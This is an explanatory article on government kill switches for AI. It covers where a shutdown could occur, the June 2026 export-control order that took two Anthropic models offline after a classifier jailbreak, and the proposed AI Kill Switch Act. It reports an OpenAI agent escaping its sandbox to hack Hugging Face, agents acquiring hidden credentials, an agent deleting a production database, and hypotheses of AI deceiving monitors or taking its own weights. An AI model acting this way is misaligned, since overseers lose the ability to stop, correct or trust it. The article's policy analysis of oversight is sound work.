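# Government kill switches for AI models: proposals, objections and precedents

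## What is a government kill switch for AI, and where could it sit?

A kill switch for artificial intelligence is any standing means of stopping an AI model, or the hardware running it, on command. It is a government kill switch if a government can give that command, either by throwing the switch itself or by ordering a company to do so. Refineries and chemical plants have long had similar systems, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts from this comparison.

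An AI model is a file, and copies of it may be running in a dozen buildings controlled by several companies. It therefore has no single shutoff point, unlike a refinery, where somebody on site knows which valve to close. So people use "kill switch" for anything from cancelling one customer's login to installing a circuit that could disable every processor of a given type.

Governments want such a power mainly because they fear loss of control, where an AI system acts on its own and human oversight fails to restrain it. US representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a kill switch bill in July 2026. The announcement from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cited an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Supporters of kill switches also worry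 about people misusing AI for cyberattacks or for help with chemical and biological weapons, even when the model is working as designed.

### How a model gets from training to a user

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model by feeding text and other data into a very large network of adjustable numbers. A program repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the network's predictions. Training can take months on AI chips, processors built for this kind of arithmetic, which operators install by the thousand in data centres. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

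Inference is the running of a trained model to produce answers or actions. A server loads the model's weights into the memory of a group of AI chips, which compute a reply to a user's request piece by piece. In an AI agent, software carries out the model's output as an action, such as opening a web page or running a command, then feeds the result back to the model and repeats the process. A popular model runs as many identical copies at once, so stopping it means stopping all of them. This doesn't destroy the model, because the weights stay on disk and somebody can load them again.

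Developers often rent their hardware from a cloud provider, a company that owns data centres and leases out computing over the internet. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study of whether US authorities could cut an AI system's electricity, notes that the sites that could run a dangerous model are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. The problem is greatest with open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights and the developer has no way to switch off the copies.

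### Where someone could stop it

A request to an AI model passes through the user's account, the developer's service and a cloud provider's machines on its way to a chip. Those machines depend on a building's power and network connections. Someone could stop the request at any of these points.

The least drastic place for a kill switch is the account. A developer can cancel one customer's access, or revoke the credentials (passwords, keys, tokens) that an agent needs to enter other systems. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has built a product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). However, an agent may hold credentials no human knows about, and Colgan and colleagues report signs that agents in testing have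 already acquired some.

The developer can also withdraw the model from its service for all users, but this stops only the copies the developer runs. Other copies can be outside its control without having been stolen. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model's weights, retrains the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent on leased machines. The developer has a contract with the firm but no control over the agent or the hardware.

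In that case the shutdown has to go through whoever runs the machines. A cloud provider or data centre operator can shut down particular servers if it is reachable and willing, and a court can compel an unwilling one, though not quickly. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues for preserving this option. It recommends that states limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer those buyers towards renting instead, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres that officials can track.

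A kill switch could also sit at the data centre, though it would be cruder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes unplugging a whole data centre, including its backup supply, from unplugging certain chips or servers while the rest keep running. Unplugging the whole site also shuts down any other computing there. Cutting the network instead requires reaching many private companies, and the system stays online if even one connection is missed. If the grid operator cuts the power, backup generators may keep the machines running. Colgan and colleagues put grid disconnection last among six responses because it is the least precise and the costliest, and conclude that US officials could not currently do it both quickly and legally.

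The remaining place for a kill switch is the chip itself. A function built into the processor could work wherever the processor ended up, even if its owner ignored regulators, but only chips made with the function would have it. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes such a design, acknowledges that new hardware takes years to develop and even longer to replace older hardware. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) favours slowing AI work down over halting the whole chip, because a halt would also stop unrelated work on the same system and not every threat calls for one.

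As a whole, these points run roughly from precise to crude, but Feldgoise and colleagues observe that each level has its own narrow and broad versions. A network operator can block one address or many, and an infrastructure operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. The people who have to know about the problem and agree to act change more consistently from point to point than precision does.

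A switch at any of these points may fail to stop some systems. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats shutdown as relatively straightforward while a system is confined to data centres. According to the paper, shutdown may be impossible if many copies are running on consumer hardware or a network of hijacked computers. It suggests research into measures as drastic as shutting down parts of the electrical grid or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. An open-weight model is partway to being this widely spread as soon as it is released, although the largest ones still need more hardware than a household owns.

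### Four questions the phrase blurs

Much of the public argument leaves out these differences. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers want kill switches but have not made clear who triggers them, what they shut off, or when using them is justified. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, written for *Scientific American* in September 2026, found that experts were still considering what an emergency stop would entail. A witness before Canada's parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, used "off-switch" more broadly, for a country's whole technical, institutional and legal capacity to restrict AI if it chooses to. It helps to compare proposals by asking who decides, who acts, what stops, and what happens if no command arrives.

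Proposals differ on who would decide to use a kill switch. Under Lieu and Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to the companies, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The government would therefore require that switch but not control it. California has yet to settle the matter, and a company-built emergency shutoff is only one of the proposals under consideration in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). For chips sold around the world, the question becomes diplomatic, because whoever can disable them remotely has leverage over every country that depends on them.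 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers this a bigger obstacle than the engineering. Researchers have suggested schemes in which several countries would have to agree before a chip could be disabled, but nobody has designed one in detail.

A shutdown order and a built-in switch differ in who acts. A shutdown order is a legal command from a government to stop or restrict a model, which the company's own staff carry out. A built-in switch is a technical function inside the product, and whoever controls it can trigger it without the company's or the owner's agreement at the time. A government can issue an order without any special equipment. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models, which in effect shut them down worldwide, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts. The AI Kill Switch Act sits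 between the two, since it would make companies maintain the ability to stop their models and let the government order them to use it. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that this arrangement would still rely on private companies cooperating.

That reliance lets a company warn officials that an order will affect a hospital, but it also lets the company stall. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable AI system might deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise shut it down, or feed them false monitoring data so that they see no reason to.

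A kill switch can stop something as small as one user's session. The AI Kill Switch Act covers inference, individual accounts and whole systems. It also has the government consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the people who depend on it to an earlier version. The simplest chip-level switch is less selective because it stops the processor and everything running on it.

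Kill switches also differ in what triggers them, a question that gets the least attention and probably matters most for security. Some stop a system when told to. Others stop it unless someone keeps renewing permission, like the "dead man's" handle on a train, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that AI chips should need a valid "operating license" to run. In another version from that year, quoted on Slashdot, a regulator would periodically renew the licence, the chip's producer would administer it, and a chip whose licence had expired would stop or slow down. Petrie's design spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each able to keep a piece of essential circuitry from working. *The Closing Window* suggests requiring chips to prove where they are in order to function, which has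 much the same effect without anyone having to order a shutdown.

If an attacker, a broken connection or an uncooperative owner blocks a stop command, the model keeps running. A blocked renewal instead stops the machine, whether it was running a rogue agent or a hospital's scheduling system. Renewal therefore suits a government worried about smuggled chips or a system that resists shutdown, but it makes every customer dependent on the renewals arriving.

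| Proposal | Who decides | Who acts | What stops | If no command arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | The company | Inference, an account or the whole system | Keeps running |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company | An advanced model | Keeps running |
| California's emergency shutoff | Undecided | Undecided; the company builds it | A frontier (most advanced) model | Undecided |
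| Chip operating licence | Licence issuer | The chip | The chip | Stops when the licence lapses |
| Embedded off-switches | Holder of the keys | The chip | The chip | Stops without fresh authorisation |
| Location-dependent chips | Government, by rule | The chip | The chip | Stops without proof of location |

The elected politicians' proposals all work through companies, while the researchers' proposals work through hardware. The critics' favourite comparisons fit the hardware proposals better. Critics compare a mandated switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US plan to hold keys to encrypted calls, because they see the switch as another backdoor, a way into a device built in for someone other than its owner, which thieves could also find. The researchers quoted on Slashdot themselves warned that criminals might target a badly made licensing system. Critics also compare the switch to the internet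 filters that some states have built into computers and networks, because they fear that officials will keep a control installed against one danger and use it against new targets. A shutdown order involves no key and no built-in control, so the dispute over orders is mostly about who may issue one and on what evidence.

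## What happened when the US government cut off two AI models in June 2026?

The clearest example so far of a shutdown order came on Friday 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. It couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Most users did not get access back until 1 July.

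### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to some partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use the company's models to find and patch software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block what look like requests for help with hacking.

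Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing, found a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards (a jailbreak), and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces what followed to a call on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials while discussing something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Officials were already uneasy about Anthropic. According to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had also added about 50 organisations to a Glasswing list that the government had approved, among them a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The company was also in court with the Pentagon over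 a separate blacklisting.

On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It required a licence before the models went "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models kept running.

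The order covered only foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the company acknowledged that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A company that already checked its users' nationality could have obeyed the order and kept serving Americans. The worldwide shutdown therefore happened partly because Anthropic had no such check, although anyone who knew how people sign up for Claude could have predicted the shutdown.

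### The terms on which the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, in a second letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and for organisations on an attached list, along with their foreign staff. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the list included more than 100 US institutions. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time". Fable 5, the model ordinary customers had been using, remained unavailable.

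Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic announced it the same day. Lutnick confirmed it on X, writing that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms in Lutnick's letter to the company, which Reuters read. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

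Anthropic's own list of promises is more specific. The company will give government testers expanded access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It presents much of this as work it was already doing. Under Lutnick's terms, though, access to the models now depended on the promises, so he could still switch the models off after restoring them.

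### How export law became a shutdown power

Lutnick used export control law, since no statute had been written for shutting down AI models. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a licence before they leave the country. The detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use something, so blueprints can need a licence just as a machine can.

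Export law also applies inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Showing controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in a San Francisco office, for example, counts as exporting it to Canada. Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, which is why the order applied to some of Anthropic's own researchers.

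BIS usually controls a new item by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. An "is informed" letter is much quicker. BIS tells one company in writing that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, and the requirement applies immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that BIS had used such letters before, to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters are confidential, and the public saw the text of this one only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

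Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the finding of such a risk had some factual support, given what the public knew about the models' hacking abilities. But it knows of no precedent for using that finding to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, though Commerce could argue that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere.

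### Is using a model remotely an export?

These export laws affect Anthropic's customers only if the company exports something when a person in Paris asks Claude a question. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the government's legal framework plausible on its face, but his reading depends on what Commerce meant to control.

The model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. They stay on the server when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would restrict Anthropic's foreign employees but wouldn't affect ordinary users. It might even cut off access for researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

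Commerce might instead treat dangerous answers as exports. If the regulations cover equipment and software for cyberattacks, and the model writes information necessary to develop them, that answer is arguably controlled technology. This would justify blocking such answers. To justify cutting off all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be relied on to catch them, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein calls the broadest theory, that any remote use of a model is an export, "far from clear".

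*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, goes further. A deemed export requires a "release", and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives a reply, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The essay also doubts the theory about dangerous answers, because Lutnick's letter named the two models and specified no category of output.

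Commerce's most promising reply is to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to Claude, so it is badly placed to argue that using a model gives nothing away. The essay answers that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer executes, yet the rule on deemed exports leaves object code out. If the chance of laborious reconstruction doesn't count there, it is hard to see why it should count for a chatbot. The comparison is imperfect, because a rival who distils a model wants its abilities and doesn't need the original weights, but Commerce would still have to explain why the two cases should be treated differently.

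Commerce's own earlier opinions are a bigger difficulty. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting foreigners use cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on this ever since, and according to Mayer Brown the opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

Congress was meanwhile working on the assumption that existing export controls did not cover remote access. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS control a foreign person's use of a regulated item over a network, including a cloud service, if the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its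 sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still pending in June.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power Lutnick claimed. The evidence is decent but not conclusive, because one chamber's vote in 2026 can't determine what a 2018 act means, and legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency arguably already has. Representative Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said only that existing laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access. Much of the debate also concerned Chinese firms renting American chips, which is a different transaction from using a chatbot.

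BIS has since regulated some remote use by controlling chip exports rather than the act of logging in. Under an interim rule issued in November 2026, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips abroad if it knows they will go into a data centre that sells large amounts of computing power to companies based in certain countries (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Wiley's lawyers think the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access without entirely overturning it.

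No court has ruled on the government's legal theory for the June order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority under the 2018 act. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented Legion. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, had told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Even if he is right, the order kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days.

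### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls when Amodei declined. New Kerala (2026) also quotes Sacks arguing that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" in need of regulation, so it could hardly now call the jailbreak minor.

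Anthropic said on 12 June that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to the company, this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said the government had supplied only verbal evidence. By 30 June, Anthropic had given a more detailed account, which added that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. But the company said every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

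The two sides agree that the jailbreak worked and that Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 when officials first asked. They disagree about how to measure the danger. Sacks was concerned that someone had got through a barrier between the public and a cyberweapon, while Anthropic looked at what an attacker gained that wasn't available elsewhere. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a user could get past them and still reach nothing worse than routine security work.

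By Anthropic's measure, the public evidence supports the company. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's findings and also described prompts for defensive work. But Anthropic made the model comparisons itself, and officials may have had information about likely attackers that they did not share.

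Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, so Sacks was right that the company could patch it, though it took longer than 90 minutes. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

### Who felt the shutdown

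Legion LegalTech, the best-documented customer, told the court that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform" (quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026) and that each day without the model eroded its ability to survive. The company had a strong incentive to make these claims because it was seeking an injunction, and Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days. Anthropic's older models also remained available, which presumably reduced the harm to most customers.

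Security defenders complained loudest. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the administration to reverse the order. They said that the people who patch software had lost a good tool for finding flaws. They also feared that AI companies would strip useful security abilities out of future models to avoid the same treatment, while Chinese developers and state-backed hackers carried on. The defenders did lose access, but their forecast of long-term damage is hard to check.

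The order treated allied governments the same way as adversaries. Many had already been using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The list of 26 June covered US institutions, so the allies had to wait longer. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over access to Mythos 5 for its international Glasswing partners. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight", and some European lawmakers called the American power a kill switch. The Just Security essay also notes that a week before Washington made Anthropic cut off allied governments, a presidential memorandum had told US national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system their own personnel depended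 on.

The episode probably made it harder for other developers to refuse government requests. On 26 June, two weeks after its competitor received the order, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

### A power without a published standard

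Lutnick used a letter to stop two models worldwide in under five hours, without any special chip, data centre control or new law. He needed a company that controlled its own models and was willing to obey. The same letter would not have stopped Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic does not run, or any open-weight model already released.

Lutnick also had no published test for when to use the power. On 18 June four House members from both parties, including Ted Lieu, later a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, sent him twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence supported the order, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard. They also asked what would get the order lifted, who would decide, and whether the department had followed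 the interagency and public notice process that the law on emerging technologies requires. They requested a reply by 26 June. In a letter to Anthropic of that date, Lutnick mentioned "significant progress", but Axios could not establish exactly how the company had dealt with his concerns.

Urgency was a reasonable argument for suspending the models on the first evening, before any rules were written, but a much weaker one for Lutnick not publishing his reasons in the 18 days that followed. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, attackers could have used it while BIS drafted a regulation, and a suspension can be reversed. Commerce's spokesman, Benno Kass, defended the department by pointing to how much it had done in two weeks. Mayer Brown also notes that the letters don't prevent Commerce from publishing a technical threshold for all developers later.

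Anthropic never objected to the government having this power, and Amodei had called for a similar one two days before the letter. The company wanted a process set out in law and a common severity scale for jailbreaks. Its draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, a result that would favor Anthropic, which drafted the scale. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the standards and the procedure.

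## What would the proposed kill switch laws require?

Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 came back online. It would set out how the government can order a shutdown, which events justify an order, and how the company can object. Lieu's office published a draft dated 13 July. The introduced bill has the same thresholds, deadlines, fines and exclusion for testing, judging by the summary in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Some British MPs want the switch in data centres instead, and California is reconsidering an idea from a bill that its governor vetoed in 2024.

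### Which companies would need a switch

The Act applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, the amount of computing power needed to reach that threshold would slowly rise.

The Act covers a company that runs such a system, or a product built on one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Anyone who runs or shares a system purely for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith thinks the bill is aimed at the developers of the most advanced models and the first companies to build systems on them. Few firms earn that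 much from AI, so the Act is unlikely to cover an ordinary business that uses a chatbot.

The wording of the revenue test allows two readings. If "such technology" means one particular model, the developer of a model released in June would owe no duties for it until the following January at the earliest, because the model earned nothing the year before. If it means all models above the training threshold, the test would count everything a company earns from them, which would bring in the largest developers immediately. Regulators would presumably prefer the second reading.

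The Act would not cover a model that a laboratory keeps for its own staff, because the laboratory does not offer it to anyone else. Open-weight developers may also fall outside the Act, since they can earn little from weights they give away, and it is unclear whether a download is "similar" to a hosted service. A cloud company that made enough money from hosting the same weights could still be covered.

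The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. The Secretary would weigh the burden on small businesses, a system's possible use in cyberattacks or weapons development, and how its developer releases the weights. The dollar figures in the definitions could therefore change. This flexibility suits a fast-moving field, but it also lets one official change who is subject to a shutdown power without a new act of Congress.

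### What the switch would have to do

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would write rules requiring each company to maintain the ability to stop the system's inference, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The company would also have to report a covered incident, meaning one of the events that could justify an order, within 15 days of learning about it.

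The ability to suspend accounts is the least clear of these. A company would need to be able to suspend any user whom it or the Secretary identifies as likely to cause a covered incident, break the law or break the service's terms. But the Secretary's power to give orders appears in a separate part of the draft and applies only after an incident has happened. It isn't obvious what a company must do if the Secretary flags a user before then.

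The draft bill does not oblige the Secretary to try a milder step before ordering a shutdown, although *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu's (2026) fullest defence of the bill, describes the response as "graduated by design: restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do." When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider both the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require milder measures. An emergency order must be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out a shutdown over something trivial.

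Within 180 days, CISA would also publish voluntary standards for shutting down an AI system. The binding rules are due at 90 days, so companies might have to build their switches before they see those standards. The draft sets no schedule of drills, so a faulty switch might go unnoticed until it is needed. CISA could investigate a company at any time, but it would be required to check only after an order, when it must verify through an audit, an inspection or the system's operating data that the company complied.

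### What would count as an emergency

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The draft lists four:

- Someone or something sabotages, or interferes with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
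- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, and getting hold of its own weights.

Only the provision on deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm, so the others could apply to smaller incidents. Lieu writes that in April an AI agent deleted a software company's entire production database because it had decided to "fix" a problem with login credentials. If the agent ran on a covered model, the Secretary could plausibly call this a loss of control, which would arguably satisfy the legal condition for an order. A shutdown of a leading model over one lost database is unlikely, and the proportionality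 requirement should prevent it.

This low threshold makes sense because a system that deceives its monitors may do no visible damage until it is very hard to stop. A law that applied only after ten deaths would be little use against such a system.

An emergency order also requires that the incident has already happened. Supporters have described a more preventive power. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in the announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the draft, a credible risk isn't enough for an emergency order, but it can trigger the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider putting in the rules.

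None of the four incidents counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft defines red-teaming as testing that uses adversarial methods to find flaws, in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". Some exclusion is necessary because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests. Without one, they would have to report ordinary test results as emergencies, and some would probably test less.

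### From the order to the courtroom

Before giving an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to act as soon as practicable. It would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn operators and users how the order may affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has obeyed. Preserving the weights would make a mistaken shutdown reversible, and investigators could use the records. The Secretary would also send Congress a report on the order and the finding behind it, though the draft sets no deadline for the report.

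After the Secretary shuts down a model, the company has two days to ask for reconsideration, and the model stays off in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, so a company that petitions at the deadline could wait a week from the shutdown for an answer. If none comes by then, the petition fails automatically.

The company would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. The draft sets no deadline for the court and no expiration date for an order. It also doesn't give customers a right to challenge an order, so a firm like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June shutdown, would need another legal basis for a challenge.

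Keeping the model off during an appeal is harsh but hard to avoid, since otherwise a company could keep a dangerous system running by filing a petition. It is harder to defend sending the first appeal to the Secretary, who issued the order and can leave it in force by not replying. The best defense is that the company doesn't appear to need the Secretary's decision before going to court, where a judge could hear an urgent case within days.

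Violating the emergency provisions could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $20 million is nearly fifteen times its daily revenue from the technology. Before imposing a fine, the Secretary would have to give notice and offer a hearing, and would consider good faith and past violations. A company that fixed a technical defect within 30 days of finding it would not have broken the law. The Attorney General could also take a company to court, which may be the more serious threat to a developer with billions in revenue.

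Non-public information that companies gave the Secretary would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so the public might never see the evidence for a shutdown. Congress would get a report, which the confidential letter in June did not guarantee.

### Would the Act have applied to the events behind it?

The draft's definitions are a poor fit for both the break-in at Hugging Face and the hacking abilities that led to the June order, although Lieu's office claims that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents".

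OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. It had been running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking ability, which it said "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the attacking agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model the company had not yet released. Lieu said that the system took tens of thousands of actions after escaping its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and that several agents had been exchanging messages about vulnerabilities and successful exploits.

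This looks like a loss of control, because OpenAI wanted its agents to hack but not to hack another company. However, Broadband Breakfast points to two obstacles: the attack began inside a structured test, and the Act deals with systems that a company offers to others, but OpenAI had not yet released this model.

A government lawyer could answer that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, because red-teaming has to take place in a controlled environment and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. That reading is sensible, but "other structured testing" has no such condition, and OpenAI could argue that its agents were still working on the evaluation. To avoid relying on the unreleased model, the lawyer could also point to the GPT component, which Lieu's office identifies as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had begun offering GPT-5.6 to partners in June. But a model released in 2026 had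 no sales in 2025, so the revenue problem would remain.

The Secretary might have won this argument eventually, but could have issued the order without waiting for the D.C. Circuit to decide it, because an appeal would not have paused the order.

The June jailbreak is a worse fit. Fable 5 did not resist a shutdown or hide anything from a monitor, and neither side reported deaths or damage. Officials feared that people might misuse the model, but the risk of misuse is not on the draft's list of incidents. Lieu's strongest argument would be that a jailbroken model disobeys its developer in a high-stakes setting, which is one of the draft's examples of losing control. But a model that finds software flaws because a user asked it to isn't obviously pursuing an unintended goal of its own. The jailbreak of Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days, also came from researchers at Amazon, so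 Anthropic could have argued that it was a product of structured testing.

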